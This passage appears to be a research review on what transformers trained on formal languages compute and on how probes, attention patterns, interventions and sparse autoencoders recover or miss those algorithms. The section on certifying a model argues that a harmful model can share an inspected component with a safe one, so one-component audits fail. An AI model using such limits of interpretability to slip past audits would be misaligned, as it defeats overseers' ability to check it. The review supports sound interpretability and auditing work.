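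Later papers extend the theory but keep the idealisation. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for such questions. It also discusses an extension, C*-RASP, whose guarantees assume that transformers trained on ever longer strings or larger vocabularies converge on a single algorithm. According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), if a C*-RASP program refers to nearby positions or fixed offsets, the guarantee holds only for transformers with absolute position encodings.

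*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far, but reports that nobody can compute how long the training strings must be for C-RASP programs in general. The required length can be computed for a finite-precision fragment of C-RASP, but it may be exponential, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly transformers generalise in experiments. The paper obtains a polynomial bound by measuring strings after compressing their repeated parts.

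Because this length is not computable, even a developer who has proved that a correct C-RASP program exists has no general way to calculate when the training strings are long enough. Testers faced a similar problem in the earlier example of a counter that stops at 10, where they did not know how deep their strings had to go.

### Shortcuts that work only at familiar lengths

Transformers can do well on PARITY at the lengths they trained on, even though no C-RASP program exists for it. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) explain how in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. A transformer could imitate a finite-state automaton by using one layer for each of the automaton's steps, but it would then need as many layers as the string has symbols. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the string's length.

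One shortcut treats each symbol as an operation on the state. In PARITY, 1 means "switch" and 0 means "keep". The first layer combines neighbouring operations in pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on, so eight symbols take three layers and 1,024 take ten. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite-state automaton, and that the number of layers needed is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

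For each automaton in a large class called solvable, a fixed number of transformer layers is enough to simulate it on strings of any length, although the MLPs may have to grow with the length. The proof breaks the automaton into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten. An automaton that tracks every rearrangement of five objects is not solvable. A transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width cannot simulate it on long strings unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are equal.

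A one-layer transformer can solve PARITY. A head attends equally to all tokens to count the 1s, and the MLP converts that count into "odd" or "even". The training data doesn't determine what the MLP should do with counts larger than any it has received. Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers learned shortcuts for a wide variety of automata, and that these shortcuts generalised poorly to unseen lengths. Training the models to write out intermediate states, with attention biased towards recent tokens, led them to learn the step-by-step solution instead.

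Shortcuts make an automaton's current state harder to find inside a model, even for a researcher who knows the automaton. In a model that combines operations, the middle layers represent what a block of symbols would do to any starting state. A probe trained to find the current state could fail in those layers even though the model eventually computes it correctly.

### The balance condition

The shortcut results compare solutions with different numbers of layers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, show that even two-layer transformers can solve the same bracket task in many ways. They call a method myopic if it examines one part of a model in isolation, such as a single attention pattern or weight matrix. Earlier researchers had reported stack-like attention heads, which attend mainly to the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues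 asked whether a good model must have such a head.

They considered two-layer transformers on Dyck languages with a depth cap. The first layer is what they call minimal, meaning that its output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and the depth after that bracket. The second layer then has to find the type of the last unmatched opening bracket.

Suppose the model has read `([]` and must predict the next closing bracket. The answer is `)`, and it stays `)` however many further `[]` pairs come after the opening `(`. A correct model must therefore be able to ignore matched pairs. The balance condition expresses this requirement in terms of attention. Write score(x, q) for the query-key product that determines how much attention position q pays to bracket x. For every matching pair and any two closing brackets q and q′ that each leave at least one bracket open:

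```
score(open, q) − score(close, q) = score(open, q′) − score(close, q′)
```

The difference between the scores of the two brackets in a pair must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them.

To see why this is necessary, write u(x) for what bracket x contributes to the head's output before normalisation:

```
u(x) = exp(score(x, q)) · value(x)
```

Let v be the total contribution of the original prefix. After we insert β copies of a matched pair, the total is

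```
v + β · s,   where s = u(open) + u(close)
```

Layer normalisation then rescales this total to length 1. If s is not zero, the rescaled vector approaches s/|s| as β grows, whatever v is. For example, let v be (1, 0) for the prefix `([]` and (−1, 0) for `[[]`, and let s be (0, 0.1). With no inserted pairs, the two normalised vectors are 2 apart. After 1,000 pairs they are about 0.02 apart, although one prefix still needs `)` and the other `]`. The rest of the network is continuous, so its predictions for the two prefixes must also converge. A model that is correct at every length must therefore have s = 0.

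The two contributions then cancel, so they point in opposite directions and have equal lengths. Equating the lengths and taking logarithms gives

```
score(open, q) − score(close, q) = ln( |value(close)| / |value(open)| )
```

The balance condition is that the right-hand side does not contain q. The argument assumes that every bracket's value vector is non-zero after layer normalisation subtracts the mean. In the other direction, Wen and colleagues prove that a balanced second layer can solve the task if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent and a six-layer MLP follows the attention.

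### Finding the open bracket with uniform attention

The simplest way to meet the condition is to give every token the same score, which makes both differences zero. The head then attends equally to every token, so its attention pattern is the same for all strings of a given length. The model can still find the open bracket by using the value vectors.

The second layer needs one direction in its value space for each combination of bracket type and nesting level. An opening bracket contributes +1 in its direction, and the matching closing bracket contributes −1 in the same direction. For `([]`, with a start token in front, the relevant entries are:

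| Token | Depth afterwards | Round, level 1 | Square, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `(` | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| `[` | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| `]` | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | | 1/4 | 0 |

The square brackets cancel, leaving only the round one. The residual stream also carries the type and depth of the last token, `]` at depth 1. The MLP therefore uses the entries for level 1, which encode "round", and predicts that the next closing bracket is `)`. After 1,000 more `[]` pairs, the average would fall to 1/2004, but layer normalisation would scale it back up, at least in exact arithmetic.

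The first layer can use uniform attention too, averaging +1s and −1s as in the earlier Dyck-1 example. It also averages a marker on the start token. For `([]` both averages are 1/4, and their ratio is the depth, 1. The whole model works by counting, which is possible only because the depth cap keeps the number of combinations finite. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, which reached more than 99% accuracy.

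A researcher who looked only at the attention patterns of such a model would find nothing about brackets and might conclude that it had not learned the grammar. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and infer from attention patterns that a model is parsing when it isn't. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy Dyck strings, which requires no parsing, and it reached more than 96% accuracy. In one run, some heads still attended mainly to closing brackets, as if they were parsing. The residual stream can carry each token directly to the output, so these patterns revealed nothing about how the model did the task.

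### One weight matrix, two models

Wen and colleagues prove that a single weight matrix can be uninformative, as an attention pattern can, even though weights don't depend on the input. They start with a transformer that has random weights, four times as many layers as a target transformer, and enough extra width. With high probability, they can make it approximate the target as closely as desired only by setting some of its weights to zero.

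Suppose two target transformers behave differently. For any one weight matrix in the large random network, with high probability two ways of deleting weights exist, one for each target, that make this matrix the same in both pruned networks. The large network has more layers than it needs, and the spare ones can pass their input on. The spare layers can sit at any depth, so the chosen matrix can belong to one of them in both pruned networks.

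For example, one target could count open brackets correctly and the other could stop counting at 10. An auditor who inspected only the shared matrix could not tell which model it came from. But the theorem is about specially constructed networks, and does not show that every matrix in a trained model is uninformative.

### What training produces

Training might favour interpretable solutions even if many others exist. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head on Dyck strings with two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and fewer than 28 tokens. All the models predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training.

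The researchers then compared the second-layer attention patterns of models that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured variation as the sum of squared differences between two patterns, averaged over 40 initialisations, on the prefix `[[[[]]]](((())))`:

| Model | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
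| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

The standard models' attention patterns differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do, and most were not stack-like. A researcher who described one model's pattern as "how transformers match brackets" would have been wrong about most of the others.

The figure of 0.24 complicates the argument, because the proof that many solutions exist assumes a minimal first layer, yet with one such layer fixed, training produced very similar patterns from different starting weights. Wen and colleagues suggest that this constraint guides training towards particular solutions. Patterns still varied when they changed the learning rate or the way the first layer encoded type and depth, and again most were not stack-like. Knowing which solutions are possible is therefore a poor way to predict how often training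 finds each one.

The trained models also did much worse on longer strings, so their high accuracy in the training range did not mean they had learned the general algorithm. Wen and colleagues added a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, based on the balance condition. It penalises the model if its predictions for a string change when nested matched pairs are added in front of the string. In models with a minimal first layer, this reduced violations of the balance condition and improved accuracy at lengths of 400 to 500, around 16 times the training length.

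This result is more constructive than the paper's title suggests. The size of the violation is measured from the model's internals, and in models with standard training a larger violation was associated with worse generalisation. But the measurement combines the attention scores with the value vectors, and defining it required knowing that matched brackets should cancel.

### What this means for certifying a model

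To certify a model as safe, an auditor has to rule out every harmful model that is consistent with the evidence. Inspecting one component cannot do this if a safe model and a harmful one could share that component, however rare such pairs are. An existence proof is therefore enough to show the limitation, and Wen and colleagues provide one. The limitation also applies to larger models, because extra layers can pass their input on unchanged, so the set of possible solutions only grows.

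Most interpretability claims are more modest, for example that a certain head probably carries the depth. For these claims, it matters how often training produces misleading components, and there is much less evidence about that. The evidence comes mainly from small models of a single family of languages, and the variation figures above come from one prefix. The paper's theorem about imperfectly trained models helps little because it requires an extremely small loss. With the bracket probabilities used in the experiments, the loss on strings of 33 tokens would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

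The results also concern inspecting a component rather than intervening on it. When a researcher replaces a head's output and checks whether the prediction changes as expected, the test includes the rest of the network. A uniform-attention model's attention pattern would mislead someone who read it, but swapping the second head's output between runs on `([]` and `[[]` would still change the predicted bracket. Wen and colleagues state that their findings do not contradict mechanistic interpretability that aims to understand a particular model at the circuit level. A safety claim based on a circuit would still need evidence that components outside it do not produce the harmful behaviour in another way.

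## Experiments that reverse-engineer models trained on grammars

Proofs narrow down the algorithms a transformer could run on a formal language, but researchers have to study the internals of trained models to find the one that training produces. Their evidence varies a good deal in strength. A researcher who has found the algorithm should be able to go beyond the results of probes and interventions and predict which new inputs the model will get wrong.

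### A parse tree inside GPT-2

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 Small (12 layers and about 86 million parameters) on artificial context-free grammars. They considered brackets too easy, because once a reader has matched a pair, nothing later in the string can change the match. Their own grammars are ambiguous at close range. Here are a few rules from one of them, with the symbols renamed:

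```
A → 1 2
B → 1 1
B → 1 2 1
C → B A
```

After `1 2`, a reader can't tell whether an A has just ended or a B is still incomplete. Parsers usually handle this with dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems first and stores the answers for reuse. The parser records which symbols could have produced each stretch of the string. In `1 1 1 2`, B can produce the first two tokens and A the last two. Combining these two entries shows that C can produce all four.

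The hardest grammar has seven levels of symbols, and half of its strings are longer than about 247 tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li proposed that the trained model does something like dynamic programming. If so, its activations should contain the entries that make up the correct parse. They trained a linear probe on the last layer to name the phrase that each token belongs to at every level of the tree. These are the probe's accuracies, in percent, for the hardest grammar:

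| Model | Smallest phrases | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Largest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Trained, fixed uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Untrained, random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The probe combines activations from the whole string, so it can compute part of the parse itself, which is probably why it gets so much right even on a model with random weights. It does much better on the trained model, which shows that training added information about the parse, although the training data contained no trees.

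After subtracting the average attention for each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the last token of a phrase attended most strongly to the last token of the neighbouring phrase. Dynamic programming needs this link because, to form C in the example, the model has to bring the entry for B from near the second token to the fourth.

The second row of the table weakens this part of the argument, because the model there represents the parse without the attention pattern that is supposed to build it. Every head in that model averages over a fixed number of recent tokens, whatever they are, so no head can pick out the ends of phrases. The probe still does just as well. The model's predictions are also closer to the grammar's true probabilities than those of the original GPT-2 design, though not as close as with relative positions.

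The study's evidence for dynamic programming comes from probes and attention patterns, without interventions on the trained models. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained each model only once, and attention patterns in models trained on bracket languages vary widely between training runs. They acknowledge that identifying the exact procedure is nearly impossible, because there are exponentially many ways to fill in the same table. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) has since constructed transformers that carry out the bottom-up procedure for non-recursive grammars of fixed depth. This shows that transformers can work this way, but not that training produces ones that do.

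The hypothesis also doesn't cover damaged input, which usually has no valid parse. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced about 15% of the symbols in a prefix at random, models trained on clean strings produced a correct continuation only about 30% of the time. Adding errors to the training data raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error.

### Updating a belief by hand

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started from a more precise prediction. They generated data with hidden Markov models, the probabilistic relatives of finite-state automata. A hidden Markov model moves between states at random and emits a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state. The term comes from probability theory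 and implies nothing about what a network thinks.

One of their processes has three states and the tokens A, B and C. For each token, a matrix gives the probability of emitting that token while moving from one state to another:

```
Token A     to 1       to 2       to 3
from 1      0.765      0.00375    0.00375
from 2      0.0425     0.0675     0.00375
from 3      0.0425     0.00375    0.0675

Token B     to 1       to 2       to 3
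from 1      0.0675     0.0425     0.00375
from 2      0.00375    0.765      0.00375
from 3      0.00375    0.0425     0.0675
```

To update the belief, one multiplies it by the matrix for the new token and divides by the sum of the result, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. All three states are equally likely at the start. Reading A and then B gives:

```
start                     (0.333,  0.333,  0.333)
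times matrix A            (0.2833, 0.0250, 0.0250)   sum 0.3333
belief after A            (0.850,  0.075,  0.075)
times matrix B            (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085)   sum 0.1632
belief after AB           (0.355,  0.593,  0.052)
```

For example, the middle entry in the fourth line is 0.85 × 0.0425 + 0.075 × 0.765 + 0.075 × 0.0425. The process is symmetric, so the belief after `BA` is (0.593, 0.355, 0.052).

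Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this process, with one head per layer, 64 numbers in the residual stream and a context of ten tokens. A linear probe multiplies those 64 numbers by a matrix and adds a constant. If the model represents beliefs linearly, the same matrix and constant should turn the activations after `AB` into roughly (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) and those after `BA` into (0.593, 0.355, 0.052). The probe could not produce both results from a model that only counted tokens, since each prefix contains one A and one B.

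The same probe has to work for every other prefix. The correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The probe recovered this shape from the last layer with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. It still worked when the researchers fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, it mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

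This process is a weaker test than the fractal suggests. From the matrices one can work out that

```
probability that A comes next = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state 1)
```

and the same formula links B to state 2 and C to state 3. The belief therefore contains nothing beyond the next-token probabilities, which the model has to produce anyway.

A second process separates belief states from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't affect the odds of the second, but a good predictor has to remember it to get the third right. Distances between the belief states that Shai and colleagues recovered from the model matched the true distances well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The probe needed the activations of all layers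 together because no single layer contained the whole belief state.

Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the model has a circuit for updating beliefs. They also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the second task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly, so a failed linear probe would not show that a model lacks the information.

### Whether the model uses the belief

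The hand calculation processes tokens one at a time, whereas an attention head combines all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as building up the belief state, within the limits of the architecture, by moving information through the space of possible beliefs. It extends the 2024 result by addressing how the model computes the belief as well as where the belief ends up.

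Several studies in 2026 looked for belief states in models trained on ordinary text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B sequences from 40 hidden Markov models and recovered the belief states with linear probes. A probe trained for one process worked well for similar processes and badly for dissimilar ones. For most of the processes, the activations contained more information about the belief state than short-range patterns could provide.

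*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tested a more realistic setting, in which a hidden variable with eight states influenced natural-looking documents. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The probe's accuracy at identifying the current state was 57.7%, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. The model still represents a belief about the hidden variable, but much more noisily than the small models do.

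These results show what a probe can read out of the model, and the worked example suggests a way to test whether the model uses it. The probability that A comes next is 0.348 after `AB` and 0.504 after `BA`. If a researcher replaces the belief in a run on `AB` with the one from `BA`, the model's probability for A should rise by about 0.16. If the probability stays the same, the model is not using the belief at that point, no matter how accurate the probe is.

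In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe recovered the belief from OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model, with a high R², but interventions had no effect on the model's predictions, even when they replaced the full residual stream. Interventions generally had larger effects in settings where a model predicted well. The OLMo result is the best reason to treat the other probe findings as incomplete. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) also examines the difference between what a probe can decode and what a model uses, in transformers trained on bracket sequences.

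*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A proposed set of internal states must reproduce the transitions of the process on held-out data, and intervening on each state must have the effect specific to that state. The paper also uses an untrained transformer as a comparison, much as Allen-Zhu and Li did.

### Two ways to track a permutation

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, predicted what several rival algorithms would look like inside a model. The model's task is to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements and report the order after each one. A finite-state automaton needs 6 states for three objects and 120 for five. Fixed-depth transformers probably can't simulate the five-object automaton on long strings.

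One candidate is Liu and colleagues' shortcut, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. It combines neighbouring rearrangements into blocks that double in size at each layer.

Another candidate, called parity-associative, starts with a simpler calculation. Every rearrangement consists of an even or odd number of swaps. Exchanging the first two of three objects takes one swap, while moving the first object to the end takes two. A model can count the odd rearrangements to find out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. The result rules out half of the possible orders, and the model then identifies the right one among the rest by combining neighbouring rearrangements.

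Li and colleagues tested the candidates with probes and with what they call prefix patching. They took two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement and ran the model on one of them. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations for the first few tokens with those from the other run and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. The candidates predict different results:

| Algorithm | Probe for the order | Probe for even or odd | Prefix patching |
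|---|---|---|---|
| One step per layer | Accuracy rises steadily with depth | Rises in the same way, if at all | The prefix needed grows by one token per layer |
| Fixed number of layers | Perfect after a few layers | Perfect after a few layers | Has an effect only in those first layers |
| Associative | Accuracy rises exponentially with depth | Rises in the same way, if at all | The prefix needed grows exponentially with depth |
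| Parity-associative | Accuracy rises exponentially with depth | Perfect after a few layers | Same as associative, but only if both sequences are even or both are odd |

The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, kept a tenth for analysis, and trained models on the rest. Most of the models began as Pythia-160M, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Some models matched the associative predictions and others matched the parity-associative ones, and the probing results always agreed with the patching results. When they patched the middle layers of parity-associative models, the answers had the wrong parity, as the hypothesis implies.

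The attention patterns also supported this conclusion. Parity-associative models had heads in the early layers that attended mainly to odd rearrangements. In one model for three objects, the strongest of these heads favoured odd rearrangements at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest head in an associative model. The attention patterns are good evidence here because interventions had already led to the same conclusion.

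The two algorithms also fail differently. As sequences grew longer, parity-associative models began to get the exact order wrong while still getting the parity right for a while. In associative models, which were generally more accurate on long sequences, both failed at the same length. An auditor who knew which algorithm a model had learned could therefore predict what kind of mistake it would make on sequences longer than any in training.

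The explanation is less successful at predicting when those mistakes begin. Twelve layers of doubling could in principle handle 4,096 rearrangements, but accuracy dropped sharply close to the training length of 100, so something outside the idealised algorithm must set the limit. Li and colleagues describe their predictions as necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm, which means a model could match the predictions without using the algorithm. The second stage of the parity-associative algorithm also remains unclear. For three objects, the representation splits neatly into parity and one of three clusters, but different models grouped the orders differently. For five objects, it splits less cleanly.

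A model with twelve layers could never take 100 steps at one step per layer, so the fact that they found no sign of this method also tells us little. It is more informative that the models for three objects did not learn the method that needs only a fixed number of layers, even though such a method exists for that task. In a pilot for *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), a looped transformer came closer to stepwise behaviour, with the number of correct positions growing by about one with each loop. However, the pilot was a single run that missed its accuracy targets, and the paper excludes it from its main evidence.

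The models also had unusual help in training, because they received the correct order after every rearrangement. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found that transformers quickly lose the ability to track permutations when the training data shows the state less often. Ordinary text rarely states the full situation after each event, so models trained on it may not learn either algorithm. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use these mechanisms to follow situations described in words.

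### Equal scores from different mechanisms

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used interventions to compare the two architectures. State space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size summary that they update at each token. The first task was associative recall, where a model receives pairs of keys and values and then a query. For example, after `A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C`, it should output 3, the value paired with C.

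The researchers trained small models, mostly with two layers, on lists of 32 pairs. To find where the information about the relevant key is between the two layers, they replaced that key with a different one and restored the original activation at a single token between the layers. The numbers are the average probability, in percent, that the widest models assigned to the right answer. The Based architecture combines a simplified form of attention with short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it.

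| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

In the attention model, the first layer copies the key to the value beside it, and the second layer uses this copy to find the answer. This is the induction mechanism that Olsson and colleagues (2022) described in language models. In Mamba, the first layer already brings the information to the query. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.

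If this is right, Mamba should be able to solve the task with one layer, but attention should not. Arora and colleagues trained one-layer versions and found that attention failed, while Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, higher than its 91.25% with two layers. A prediction based on interventions on one set of models therefore held for a different set.

Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's layers and revised their description. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, Mamba's short convolutions moved information about the key to the next key in the list, and the rest of the layer then retrieved it. They now class this as a form of induction too, because it first links key to value and then looks up the link. Their earlier interventions between layers were correct but too coarse to show this.

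In their second task, the strings come from a PCFG and the model must identify the parent of a given symbol in the tree. A key and its value can now be several tokens apart, as they often are in English. The architectures mostly used the same mechanisms as before, but Mamba without short convolutions, which could not learn associative recall at all, scored 93.4% on the grammar task using two-layer induction. A researcher who tried only the simpler task would have concluded that Mamba depends on short convolutions for this kind of recall.

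The mechanism did not fully predict accuracy. When Arora and colleagues withheld a fifth of the possible question-and-answer pairs from training, the widest attention model scored about 96% on pairs it had seen and 68% on new ones, although interventions pointed to largely the same mechanism in both cases. Attention and Mamba also generalised better than most of the other architectures, despite retrieving the answer in different ways.

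Side by side, the four studies differ most in what could have proved them wrong:

| Study | Read out by probes | Use shown by interventions | Confirmed predictions about new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Phrases at each level of the parse | None | None about errors |
| Shai and colleagues | Belief states | None | None about errors |
| Arora and colleagues | Not the method used | Location of the key information | Which architectures fail with one layer |
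| Li and colleagues | Order and parity at each layer | How information moves between tokens, layer by layer | Which errors appear first on long sequences |

Li and colleagues have the strongest case overall, because three kinds of evidence agree and could have supported a rival algorithm instead. However, in their later experiments they used the pattern of errors to decide which algorithm a model had learned, so only the models they also probed and patched count as tests of the prediction.

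### Training again from another start

Retraining a model does not reliably produce the same algorithm. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, changing only the order of the training data could switch a model from one algorithm to the other. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been trained on text first, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned.

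Researchers could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict parity later learned the parity-associative algorithm. Models first trained on next-token prediction, using documents with the same symbols and uneven word frequencies, always learned the associative algorithm. Starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them had no clear effect: two of five GPT-2 models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

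Models also learn different solutions to other tasks. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports two solutions to sorting. It cites Zhao and others (2025), who found that results for counting and addition varied substantially between random starts, and Moisescu-Pareja and others (2025), who argue that some solutions that look different are the same algorithm implemented with different weights.

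Two models trained on the three-state process above could easily both compute the belief correctly but store it along different directions in their 64 dimensions. A probe fitted to one would fail on the other, even though both use the same algorithm. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examined this problem in two-layer Dyck models. Five models trained from independent random starts differed in how they represented features at the input and output. For a second group, the researchers copied the input and output weights from one trained model and froze them, so that only the weights in between could differ.

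*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a shared interpretation without relying on such labels. Two models share an interpretation if the same compiled program is a causal abstraction of both, meaning that interventions on the program's variables and on the corresponding parts of each model have matching effects. The paper tests its methods on models built to implement the same program with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) argues that what training runs have in common is more fundamental than their differences.

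The permutation models cannot be reconciled in this way, because their two algorithms make different errors on long sequences. A developer who analyses one training run therefore can't assume that the next will make the same errors, even if only the order of the data differs.

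## Experiments that test interpretability methods against a known answer

If each training run can produce a different algorithm, researchers have to analyse every model separately, and they need methods they can trust. The theorem about shared weight matrices shows that nobody can certify a model from one component alone. For most other methods, only experiments can show where they fail. Models trained on formal languages are useful for these experiments because researchers know at least part of the right answer, whereas nobody knows the right answer for a large language model.

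Here too, a failure is more informative than a success, because a method that finds nesting depth in a model trained on bracket strings may still miss it in a large model, which mixes such information with thousands of unrelated properties.

Knowing the grammar is not enough to identify the model's algorithm, so researchers need another way to check an interpretability method. They can intervene on the model, compare a simplified copy with the original, or build a chosen algorithm into the model.

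### What sparse autoencoders find in grammar models

Menon and colleagues tested SAEs on transformers trained on Dyck-2, on a fragment of English, and on arithmetic expressions in prefix notation, where each operator comes before its operands. To write a valid arithmetic expression, a model needs to know how many more complete expressions are required. This count starts at 1, and a token that takes n operands changes it by n − 1:

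| Token read | Operands | Expressions still required |
|---|---|---|
| start | | 1 |
| binary operator | 2 | 2 |
| unary operator | 1 | 2 |
| digit | 0 | 1 |
| digit | 0 | 0 |

Each SAE took the output of the first of the model's two layers, a vector of 128 numbers, and rewrote it using between 128 and 1,024 latents. Some SAEs used the usual penalty on active latents, and others used top-k, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

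The researchers inspected the latents by hand and found many that matched features of the grammar. In the arithmetic model, one latent's activation had a correlation of 0.972 with whether the count was 1. In the English model, the latents for verbs, adjectives, adverbs and conjunctions had correlations between 0.932 and 0.999. In the Dyck-2 model, the latent for a depth of 11 or more had a correlation of 0.924, and another latent took related values at an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it.

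These results depended heavily on the settings. To measure how much an SAE preserves, Menon and colleagues replaced the first layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model write strings, and counted how many were valid. These are the percentages for top-k SAEs, averaged over SAE sizes and values of k:

| Normalisation | Dyck-2 | Arithmetic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.27 | 99.88 | 92.46 |
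| Inputs | 50.02 | 99.76 | 80.79 |
| Inputs and decoder, with an extra learned offset | 3.48 | 69.14 | 50.12 |
| Inputs and reconstructions | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.37 |

Normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size, determined whether an SAE preserved nearly everything the arithmetic model needed or nothing usable. Part of the reason may be that rescaling the reconstruction discards information about the size of the original vector. SAEs with the usual penalty did much worse. Their best average was 33.31% on arithmetic, and they never exceeded 1.13% on the other two languages.

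### Latents that match the grammar but do nothing

Menon and colleagues then tested whether the arithmetic model used the latent for "one more expression required". They gave the model the first ten tokens of an expression, clamped the latent, and let the model finish. If the model used this latent to decide when to stop, clamping it to its maximum should have made the model write just one more expression. The prompts in the four examples they report required one, two, four and eight more expressions. The model wrote the right number each time, whether they clamped the latent to its maximum, zero or minus its maximum.

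Clamping the adjective latent in the English model worked no better, and the mix of parts of speech in the output barely changed across the eleven values tested.

The arithmetic model may still have a counter. Its expressions stayed valid, so the information needed to produce them must have come from somewhere. The latent may be a by-product of the count, or other latents may carry the same information and outweigh it. But a researcher who relied on the correlation of 0.972 would have been wrong about how to control the model.

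To get latents with real effects, Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's training loss. They take one token's latents, l₁, and find the token in the same string whose latents, l₂, are most similar. They then mix the two sets of latents and compare the resulting output with the same mixture of the two original outputs:

```
mixed latents = λ · l₁ + (1 − λ) · l₂
causal loss   = | g(mixed latents) − (λ · g(l₁) + (1 − λ) · g(l₂)) |²
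```

Here g stands for everything after the latents, namely the SAE's decoder, the model's second layer and the final scores for each token. The mixing proportion λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

With this term, the SAEs learned latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that had predictable effects. In this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, and clamping the adjective latent to a high value made nouns more common. But the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply once the mix of words changed noticeably. This is to be expected, because a latent that promotes nouns everywhere will also promote them where they are ungrammatical.

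The new term did not produce such latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and the SAEs trained with it on Dyck-2 and arithmetic had no interpretable latents. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the form of the loss, which is zero if g is linear, so training favours latents that act through the more nearly linear parts of the second layer. The MLP, with only one non-linear step, is much closer to linear than attention is.

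In this grammar, the words that can follow an adjective, a verb or an adverb don't depend on the rest of the sentence, so the MLP can handle these cases without attention. The words that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, which the model needs attention to determine. It also needs attention to track brackets or count expressions. An intervention supports this explanation. Clamping an adjective latent had almost its full effect when the researchers let the change affect only the MLP's output, and almost no effect when they let it affect only the attention output.

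The causal loss therefore finds variables that are easy to control, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most in the model's computation. In the bracket and arithmetic models, it missed the main variable.

### Whether the same problem appears in large models

Menon and colleagues expect their results to hold in larger models, where they predict that SAE latents will not always affect the computation. This is a weak prediction, because a single latent with no effect would confirm it. They also make the stronger claim that most latents have no causal effect under standard SAE training. They clamped only a few latents in very small models, so their experiments cannot establish this for large ones.

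Some latents in language models do affect the model's output. Menon and colleagues cite Bricken and others (2023), who clamped a latent for Arabic text in a one-layer language model and made Arabic more likely, and Templeton and others (2024), who clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude and changed how prominent the bridge was in its output. Marks and others (2024) used SAE latents to identify circuits for tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject.

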